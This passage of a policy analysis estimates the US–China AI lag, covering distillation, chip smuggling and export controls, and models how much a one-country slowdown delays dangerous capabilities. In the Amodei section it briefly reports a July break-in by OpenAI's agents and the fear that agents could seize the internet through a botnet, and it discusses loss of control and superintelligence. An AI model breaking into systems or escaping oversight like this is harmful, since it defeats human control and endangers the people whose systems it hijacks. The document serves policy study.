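Epoch's scores also change as new results come in. In its May 2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro led Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points. In the September data, the gap between the same two models was 10.7 points. The 2.9-point increase equals about two and a half months of progress at the frontier.

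Unreleased models create a different problem. The public lag runs from one release to another, but a capability exists as soon as a developer has finished the model. If the leader holds a model back for *h*₁ months and the follower holds its equivalent back for *h*₂ months, then

true lag = public lag + h₁ − h₂

For instance, a public lag of six months means a true lag of eight if the American developer waits three months before release and the Chinese developer waits one. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its restricted launch, according to scaling01. The public didn't get a model with a similar score until Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, so a comparison that starts from that release misses three and a half months of the American lead. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how long they hold their models back, though scaling01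 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States may add about a month to the true lag.

The relevant lag depends on the danger. Loss of control can begin inside a company before it releases a model, so the true lag matters for that risk. For criminals who depend on downloadable models, the relevant date is when someone publishes the weights.

### Different lags in different fields

In November 2025 CAISI compared GPT-5 with Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model made by Moonshot. Kimi scored slightly higher on one mathematics test, with 93.1 percent against 91.8, and about the same on a broad test of knowledge. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, it scored 40 percent and GPT-5 scored 73.5. The models differed less on the easier tests partly because both were close to full marks, which left little room for a gap.

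Chinese models can be further behind in general ability than in cyberattack skills. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind in general ability but only four months behind on cyber tasks. Kimi K3, however, was stronger in general ability than on cyber tasks. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, which would include few examples of cyberattack skills because Claude blocks advanced requests for help with attacks.

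Estimates of how far behind a model is can differ as much between testers as between fields. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across five fields in spring 2026, and UK AISI put it five months behind on short cyber tasks.

These estimates leave out the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, one of the dangers that most worry lawmakers. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it recorded only whether the model would answer and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. A government would therefore be guessing if it applied the seven-month average to biological weapons.

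### Converting months into capability

When progress is fast, a few months make a large difference. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of METR's tasks involve software. If the leader and follower both progress at this rate, a leader that is *L* months ahead can complete tasks 2^(L/3.6) times as long as the follower can. The last column below starts from METR's finding that the best public models manage tasks of up to 27 hours.

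| Lag | Leader's advantage in task length | Follower's task length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 times | 7 hours |
| 10 months | 6.9 times | 4 hours |
| 14 months | 14.8 times | 2 hours |

With a lag of seven months, then, the leader's AI can do work that takes a person three or four days, while the follower's can do one day's work. The doubling time is uncertain, but using scaling01's figure of four months only reduces the advantage from 3.8 times to 3.4. As a rough check on the Chinese lag, a reader of *How far behind are open models?* noted that METR had measured a November 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot at 58 minutes, about the same as an Anthropic model from February of that year. That is a lag of eight to nine months.

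Task length measures what one copy of a model can do, but a country with more and better chips can run more copies, and run them faster. scaling01 argues that this would matter a lot in an open conflict, and that a lag in benchmark scores therefore understates the American lead. But the lagging country's models may cost less to run. UK AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated attack with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

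A large advantage in task length may decide a military or commercial contest, but it does little to protect against dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability. The exact lag matters less for risks that continue year after year. In the earlier two-year example, which assumed a lag of one year, the leader's care removed a little over half of the total risk. It would remove 45 percent with a lag of four months and 60 percent with a lag of 14 months. By contrast, a three-month error in estimating the lag could halve the preparation window.

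### States other than the United States and China

Researchers have measured other states much less closely. The best French model in Epoch's data, Mistral Medium 3.5, came out in April 2026 and scored 142.5 points, about the same as OpenAI's o1, which was released 16 months earlier. Chinese developers had passed that level nine months before Mistral Medium 3.5 came out. The United Arab Emirates published several open models in 2023 and 2024, but the strongest, Falcon-180B, scored 14 points below GPT-4, which was released six months before it. scaling01 argues that Europe has the money and talent to compete but has not seriously tried.

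Britain is harder to classify. Epoch's comparison of countries lists Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, under both the United States and the United Kingdom. A British rule might therefore apply to part of this frontier developer's work, even though its parent company is American.

A state can obtain advanced AI without having its own developer. Any government that can afford enough chips can download and run the best open-weight model, so its access lags the frontier by roughly as much as open models do. Kimi K3 is difficult to run because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, but smaller models with similar capabilities follow. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. If that still holds, a capability that only American companies have today could be on home computers in many countries by the end of 2027.

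## Trace how capability crosses borders and what slows it

A follower can catch up by doing its own research, by reading, downloading, copying, stealing or buying what the leader has, or by hiring its people. Some of these channels depend on the leader's continued progress, while others would stay open even if every American developer stopped work.

### Training gets cheaper for everyone

Even without copying, followers would eventually reach most capabilities because the cost of training keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to better chips and better algorithms. AI chips doubled their computing power per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved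 the computation needed for image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates would cut the cost about 160-fold over four years, close to the 200-fold fall in the example.

In their model, a developer invests *i* dollars, which buy *b* computing operations, which produce a model with performance *p*:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

Here f_h describes the hardware, f_a the algorithms, and f_c the two together, which Pilz and his co-authors call compute efficiency. Improvements in hardware and algorithms have two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys more performance each year, so the largest developers reach capabilities that nobody had before.

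Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to reach in year 0, and that cost falls tenfold every two years, the rate Ho and colleagues cited. The table shows what three fixed budgets are worth over time in year-0 dollars.

| Developer | Annual budget | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
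| Follower | $100 million | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Small group | $1 million | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

The leader has the capability immediately, the follower in year 2 and the small group in year 6. By then the leader has far more advanced capabilities and has probably been the first to face several newer dangers. Pilz and colleagues conclude that supervising the largest developers can address the most severe risks for a time, and that governments should use that time to prepare for the capability's spread.

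At this rate of progress, a leader that spends *R* times as much as a follower is 2 × log₁₀(*R*) years ahead. Twice the spending gives a lead of about seven months, and ten times gives two years.

Real developers also raise their budgets. If the follower in the example doubles its spending every two years, it reaches the capability after 18 months instead of 24. The leader can also spend more, which takes it further ahead but does not delay the follower. In some fields, extra performance eventually stops being useful, as happened with software that reads handwritten digits. The leader's advantage then shrinks because the others are still improving.

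The largest developers may not be the first to build every dangerous capability. Training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from the same period. A small developer could therefore build a specialized tool that helps design a pathogen while staying well below the computation thresholds in California's and Europe's rules.

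The basic model assumes that every developer gets the same efficiency improvements and can use only the models it trains itself. In practice, leaders keep some improvements secret, and followers use models that others have trained.

### Research, publications and people

Chinese developers would make progress without American help. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, credits them with world-class talent, cheap energy and plenty of data. Anthropic thinks a shortage of chips holds them back, including in research, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments. Nobody has a good measure of how fast they would advance alone, since they have always been able to study American work. Every American release also shows them that a capability is possible, which helps even if the developer reveals nothing about its methods.

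Developers used to reveal much more about their models. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023, partly because of commercial rivalry and partly for fear of misuse. Pilz and colleagues thought that the leading developers' improvements in efficiency were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies, and otherwise through leaks and independent rediscovery. American companies had therefore largely stopped publishing such details before any government asked them to, although everything they had already published remains available.

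People carry know-how that companies do not write down. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US government commission, Lohn (2026) says China has tried to recruit researchers through rewards, such as its Thousand Talents Program, and through coercion. He says US policies that drove foreign researchers away also helped China. He does not estimate how many have left or how much know-how they took, so the size of this channel is unclear. He recommends that the United States issue more visas, admit foreign students and become more welcoming, because it has a good record of keeping the people it attracts.

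Lohn also expects know-how to become easier to steal. A spy who copies the design of an advanced chipmaking machine still lacks the experience of the engineers who keep it running. But companies are now writing that experience down for their AI agents to use, and a hacker can copy those files.

### Open weights and theft

Downloading an open-weight model is the quickest legal way to obtain a capability. American companies once led in open models, but Lohn notes that Chinese companies have overtaken them. Even large American companies use Chinese models, which they can run on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to a competitor. Open models therefore now spread capability mainly from China to everyone else, including groups that could never afford to train such models. An American ban on releasing weights would not stop most of this spread.

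The Chinese government could do more to close it. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

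The draft gives Beijing a way to hold back a future model it considers dangerous, but it is unclear whether officials will use it on open-weight releases. Chinese companies may also become more cautious for commercial reasons. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that these companies seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves, though Moonshot later released the weights of Kimi K3.

Theft can eliminate a lag, because the thief gets the finished model, perhaps before the public does. Lohn describes smuggled chips, recruited researchers and copied outputs, but no case in which China stole a frontier model's weights. He believes China's motives for doing so are growing, because frontier models now help with cyberattacks and their developers hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws. China also cannot test a restricted model like Claude Mythos without stealing it. Restricting a release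 therefore allows time to prepare but also makes the developer a more attractive target.

Few laws specify how well developers must protect their model weights. Lohn calls the cybersecurity duties in California's and New York's laws generic or abstract. He suggests that a federal agency could impose specific ones, as another agency did for pipelines and railways. Export law does not supply these requirements either. The Biden administration created an export classification for model weights in January 2025. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule that established the classification. The Trump administration formally removed the classification in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

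### The dispute over distillation

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, describes a typical case of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers cautioned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

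A stronger model can also remove errors from training data, supply step-by-step reasoning for the weaker model to imitate, or grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an analysis by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Judging whether a model has correctly translated a whole program into another programming language takes far more ability than grading a sum. The stronger model also runs on American servers, which leaves the Chinese developer's own chips free for other work.

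Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. An outside researcher estimated that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the three companies had equal shares, each would have 50 to 133 billion tokens, roughly 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimated DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model on worked examples. Some of this traffic may have been ordinary use, because resellers mix their customers' requests together.

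In April 2026, a White House memorandum accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". American officials raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

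In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had been extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

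The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The advisory also states that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5, so it would have had to collect and use the data in that time. Distillation can evidently transfer some skills across a border very fast, but it did not transfer all of them here, since Kimi K3 failed to beat Fable 5 on most of the benchmarks Moonshot chose.

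Estimating how much distillation has narrowed the gap is much harder. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The three agencies inferred its central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of effort more than of results. CNAS also argues from effort, saying that competitive companies would be making a remarkable mistake if all this work were not helping them.

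Distillation clearly helps Chinese developers, but nobody has shown that it matters more than everything else combined. CNAS concedes that measuring its effect directly would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, which could be because science and coding skills are easier to distill or because Chinese developers concentrate on the skills that earn money.

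Efforts to stop Chinese developers from distilling American models have had limited success. American developers screen new accounts, look for suspicious patterns and often hide their models' reasoning. Chinese developers get around these measures through resellers known as transfer stations. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and one reseller budgets for banned accounts as an ordinary business expense. During one campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Cloud companies that offer the same models often promise not to share customers' prompts with the developer, so no company sees a whole campaign.

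The law is also unclear. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones, but Lohn was not certain that US laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit the practice. A bill to punish it passed a House committee unanimously in April. The three agencies advise companies to share intelligence and to make answers to suspected distillers subtly less useful. If the agencies are right about Kimi K3, the extraction continued for at least several weeks after the White House memorandum.

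A developer can prevent nearly all distillation of a new model by not releasing it, or by giving access only to customers it has vetted. This costs the developer revenue, and it does not protect older models already on sale.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips are easier to control than ideas because a frontier developer needs thousands of them and only a few companies make the best ones. Many have still reached China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and news investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

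Trade records are also consistent with chip smuggling through Malaysia. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identified purchases by Chinese universities as another route.

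Until recently, a Chinese company could also rent restricted chips abroad without breaking US export law, which covered sales but not remote use. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models this way in Southeast Asia. According to Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), rented and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The best-known supplier is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented computing power to Chinese companies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that US authorities suspect Megaspeed also diverted chips to China.

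A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close the rental route. Sellers need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one, because officials see a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. The rule requires data centers and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

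It is too early to know how well this will work. A buyer can hide its identity by using a new company, and Lohn said in April that the bureau in charge of enforcement was short of money. The rule might also lead some Chinese buyers to go from renting back to smuggling.

### What tighter chip controls could achieve

In May 2026 Anthropic claimed that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted quickly. It described two scenarios for 2028. In the first, governments have tightened chip controls, stopped most smuggling and distillation, and promoted American AI abroad. China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities that American companies release in 2028. In the second, governments leave the loopholes open or relax the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's government uses them widely at home and in cyberattacks,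 while cheap Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries.

Anthropic would gain commercially from the first outcome. It sells access to closed models, and Chinese companies copy those models and undercut their prices. The policies it recommends would weaken those competitors and help American companies sell more abroad. So the claim needs support from sources other than Anthropic.

Anthropic cites a study which found that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If the leading developers on each side differed by the same factor, and training costs fell tenfold every two years, the lag would be about 25 months. But by the same formula, the recent average lag of seven months corresponds to an advantage of only two to one. America's real advantage in chips is almost certainly larger, so either Chinese developers make up much of the difference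 in other ways or chips matter less than the formula implies. If chips matter less, tighter controls would add less than Anthropic hopes. A lead of 24 months would probably also require governments to stop smuggling, foreign rental and distillation almost completely. They have never come close to doing that, so a lead of 12 months seems more realistic.

Critics often object that chip controls speed up China's own chip industry by giving it customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the country's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent. But market share can mislead, because when a government bans a company's best products, the company's share falls even if its competitors make no more chips than before.

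Output is a better measure. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve greatly by 2030 but probably not to catch up, because export controls also limit its ability to make more and better chips. Restrictions on chips thus encourage Chinese manufacturers, but restrictions on chipmaking equipment offset some of that effect.

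China also wanted its own chip industry before the controls began. Anthropic points out that Beijing's main subsidy programs predate the controls by years. According to Lohn's testimony, the US commerce secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had bought none of the chips Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Beijing apparently accepts shortages now to gain independence later, so selling it more chips might not slow its industry much. The objection could prove correct in the 2030s. For the next few years, chip controls probably lengthen the lag, though smuggling and rental have weakened their effect.

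Chip controls also limit what a follower can do with a capability it has already copied. A distilled or stolen model still needs chips to run, and a state with fewer chips can run fewer copies. This matters a lot for military use or large-scale hacking, but very little for a terrorist who needs only one copy.

### Which channels depend on the leader

A leader can slow down, or it can keep advancing but withhold its models, methods and weights. The table shows how each choice affects each channel.

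| Channel | If the leader slows down | If the leader locks up its work |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Runs dry once followers have used the existing models | Nearly stops for new models |
| Theft of weights or methods | Thieves find less that is new | Shrinks only if security is good, because secrecy raises the motive |
| Algorithms published by the leader | Fewer new ones appear | Stops, but old papers remain |
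| Open weights from the leader | Fewer new ones appear | Stops, but old copies remain |
| Open weights from followers | Continues | Continues |
| Movement of people | Continues, and may grow if researchers want faster work | Continues |
| Smuggled and rented chips | Continues | Continues |
| Independent research | Continues | Continues |

A slowdown by the leader does not immediately slow the followers, even through channels that eventually stop providing new advances. A follower seven months behind can still learn from seven months of American models that are better than its own. Training also keeps getting cheaper while the leader waits, because chipmakers and researchers elsewhere are still making improvements. The follower will still be delayed by some fraction of the leader's delay, called the *spillover share*. This share is larger if Chinese progress depends mainly on distillation,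 as Washington believes, than if distillation is one of several factors.

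## Calculate what a one-country slowdown buys

A country that slows its own AI developers postpones a dangerous capability only until another country develops it. The time gained depends on how far ahead the country was, how long the slowdown lasts, and how much it also delays the countries behind (the spillover share). A simple formula combines these quantities, but its results are illustrations because nobody has measured the spillover share and real progress is less regular than the formula assumes.

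### A simple model

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and delays itself by *d* months. If the spillover share is *s*, the follower loses *s·d* months too. Counting from the date when the leader would otherwise have reached the capability, the leader now arrives after *d* months and the follower after *L + s·d* months. The shorter of these is the delay before anyone has the capability:

delay to first arrival = min(d, L + s·d)

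The follower overtakes the leader once

d > L / (1 − s)

If the follower lags by seven months, the average since 2023, and the leader halts for 24 months with no spillover, the follower arrives on its original schedule. The halt delays first arrival by 7 months, and the other 17 months add no delay. With a spillover share of 0.5, the follower loses 12 months, so first arrival comes 19 months late. At that share, the leader would stay ahead for any halt of up to 14 months.

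| Lag | Spillover share | Delay to first arrival from a 24-month halt | Longest halt that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0 | 7 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 0.25 | 13 months | 9.3 months |
| 7 months | 0.5 | 19 months | 14 months |
| 7 months | 0.75 | 24 months | 28 months |
| 4 months | 0 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 0.25 | 10 months | 5.3 months |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 16 months | 8 months |
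| 4 months | 0.75 | 22 months | 16 months |

If the lag is four months instead of seven, the time gained from the 24-month halt falls by at most three months. But with a spillover share of 0.5, the longest halt that keeps the country ahead becomes six months shorter. An error in measuring the lag therefore matters most to a government determined to stay ahead.

A developer that works at half speed for four years is delayed by 24 months, the same as if it had stopped completely for two years.

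While the leader stays ahead, each month it slows down delays the capability's first arrival by a full month. Once it loses the lead, each extra month adds only *s* months of delay, where *s* is the spillover share. A slowdown of *d* months also shrinks the lead, the time between the leader's arrival and the follower's, from *L* months to *L* − (1 − *s*)*d*. If the leader starts seven months ahead and slows by six, it keeps a lead of four months with a spillover share of 0.5 but only one month with no spillover.

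That trade is poor for some kinds of misuse. Criminals who rely on downloadable Chinese models can't get a capability until the follower has it, so a six-month American slowdown delays them by three months if the share is 0.5 and not at all if it is zero. For loss of control, the date when any country first reaches the capability matters more.

The formula also assumes that the slowdown starts early enough. If the follower reaches the capability during the leader's halt, the rest of the halt adds no delay. With a seven-month lag and a share of 0.5, a 24-month halt gains the full 19 months only if it begins at least five months before the leader would have reached the capability. A halt that begins just before the leader's breakthrough gains 14 months.

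### How large the spillover share might be

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thinks pacing AI development in the US would slow China too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reason that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms and models to steal, but they don't say how large the effect would be. *America First*, a 2026 Substack essay, draws a similar conclusion about foreign open models from researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what has helped them catch up, but it calls its own reasoning speculation.

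Comparing research speeds gives a crude estimate of the spillover share. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. Yet the Chinese lag has not grown steadily. If copying makes up the whole difference, Chinese developers would advance at only 1/1.9, or 53 percent, of their present speed without new American work to draw on, and the spillover share would be about 0.47. But Chinese researchers may instead get more out of each chip, in which case the share is lower. A share of 0.5 is a reasonable value to try in the formula, but it is little more than a guess.

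The formula also leaves out the time spillovers take to appear. In the extreme case, a follower seven months behind loses nothing until it catches up, and then loses half a month of progress for each further month of the halt. A 24-month halt would then delay first arrival by 15.5 months instead of 19, and the leader would lose its lead after 7 months instead of 14. A short slowdown may therefore have almost no effect on China even if a long one would slow it substantially.

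Theft can change the result. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing weights or secrets. A follower that steals the newest model and can then continue alone has a lag of zero and a spillover share of zero, so an American halt gains no time. If the follower can only copy, its spillover share is one and it never overtakes. Parrack argues that American labs should use a slower pace to improve their security, which is not on track to become strong enough to stop a state.

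American companies could also slow their releases more than their internal progress, which *America First* suggests might preserve their lead. Slower releases would hold back followers that depend on distillation, but they would not prevent a loss of control inside an American company, because it would still be building the dangerous system on nearly the same schedule.

### A faster or less careful follower

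A follower may speed up if it sees a chance to take the lead. Suppose it gains *r* months for every month the leader holds back. The net spillover share is then *s* − *r*. With a seven-month lag, *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.25, a 24-month halt delays first arrival by 13 months instead of 19, and the leader can hold back for about 9 months before losing its lead. If *s* is zero and *r* is still 0.25, the same halt delays first arrival by only one month, and a halt of more than 28 months could make the capability arrive earlier than if nobody had slowed down.

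The new leader may also be less careful. How much this matters depends on whether it makes a difference who arrives first.

Suppose it doesn't, and each state adds risk for as long as it has the capability. The careful leader runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and the careless follower runs a 10 percent risk. Over the three years after the leader would normally have gained the capability, the total risk is 24.8 percent without a slowdown. A 24-month halt by the leader cuts it to 14.7 percent if the spillover share is 0.5, even though the follower gets there first. With no spillover, the halt cuts it only to 23.3 percent, so nearly all the benefit comes from delaying the careless state. Being overtaken does not raise the risk here, because the careless state would have run the same risks anyway a few months after the leader.

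Now suppose that whichever country gets there first settles the outcome for everyone, for example because the first superintelligent system prevents any others. Assume the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if the follower arrives first and 20 percent if the leader does so without slowing down. Each year of extra safety work halves the leader's figure. With a seven-month lag and a share of 0.5, the leader does best to wait almost 14 months, which lowers the risk to 8.9 percent. If it waits any longer, the follower arrives first and the risk jumps to 30 percent. With no spillover, the leader does best to wait almost 7 months, for a risk of 13.3 percent.

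A leader that does not know the spillover share has to be more cautious about slowing down. If it thinks shares of 0 and 0.5 are equally likely, waiting almost 14 months gives an average risk of 19.5 percent, because the follower takes the lead in one of the two cases. Waiting almost 7 months gives a risk of 13.3 percent whichever share is correct. These figures are invented, but any sharp penalty for losing the lead favors ending the wait well before the estimated limit.

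Real cases probably lie between these two. A careful leader that arrives first might publish safety methods that the follower adopts, or use its AI to defend other countries. It loses those chances if it arrives second.

### Amodei's case for pacing

The best-known proposal for a slowdown is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He gives two reasons for it. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (*recursive self-improvement*). The second is the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, which alarmed him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

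His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
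3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so, without halting training or technical progress. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about today's dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers use the time to improve alignment.

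In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero. The essay proposes a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier generally.

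According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei also says democracies can slow down without China by no more than their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He argues that these projects would run the alignment risks that American companies avoid, and could use AI to dominate democracies militarily even if nothing went wrong. Under the formula, this limit is correct only if the spillover share is zero. With a share of 0.5, the United States could slow by twice its lead before falling behind.

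Even so, the lead tightly limits a plan that aims for a slowdown of a year or two. With a seven-month lag, America can slow by 12 months and stay ahead only if the spillover share is at least 0.42, and by 24 months only if it is at least 0.71. With a four-month lag, the minimum shares are 0.67 and 0.83.

A longer lead would make the plan easier to carry out. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers worries about China partly by pointing to other ways of restraining it, and he supports three bills to tighten export controls. Anthropic hopes such measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. With a 12-month lead, America could slow by a year with no spillover, and by two years with a spillover share of 0.5. But if tighter controls can realistically secure a lead of only about 12 months, the second year still depends on the spillover share,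 which nobody knows.

### How much delay Anthropic's steps would buy

In November 2026 Anthropic announced two slowdowns of its own. It is waiting an extra six weeks to start its next model's *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. It has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

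The AI Futures Project put these steps into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The estimates for waiting periods use two milestones. The first is an AI that does research as well as the best human researchers and so fully automates AI development, and the second, which comes later, is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on a still later milestone, superintelligence.

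| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from their use of different milestones. A waiting period delays research again with every new generation of models, so later milestones are delayed more. Lifland assumes that companies apply the wait to every incremental improvement from January 2027, an assumption he calls generous. His figures are medians of wide distributions.

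The model represents a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. A waiting period slows this loop but doesn't stop it because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, instead assumed that there would be no progress during each wait, and that six more generations of models would lead to an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop. This simpler calculation gives a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days, compared with 37 in the model.

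The pretraining delay probably achieves so little because it interrupts only one part of the work. Anthropic's other research continues, and the postponed model can use whatever the company's researchers discover in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimated effect is slightly too low, but even double the estimate would be less than a week.

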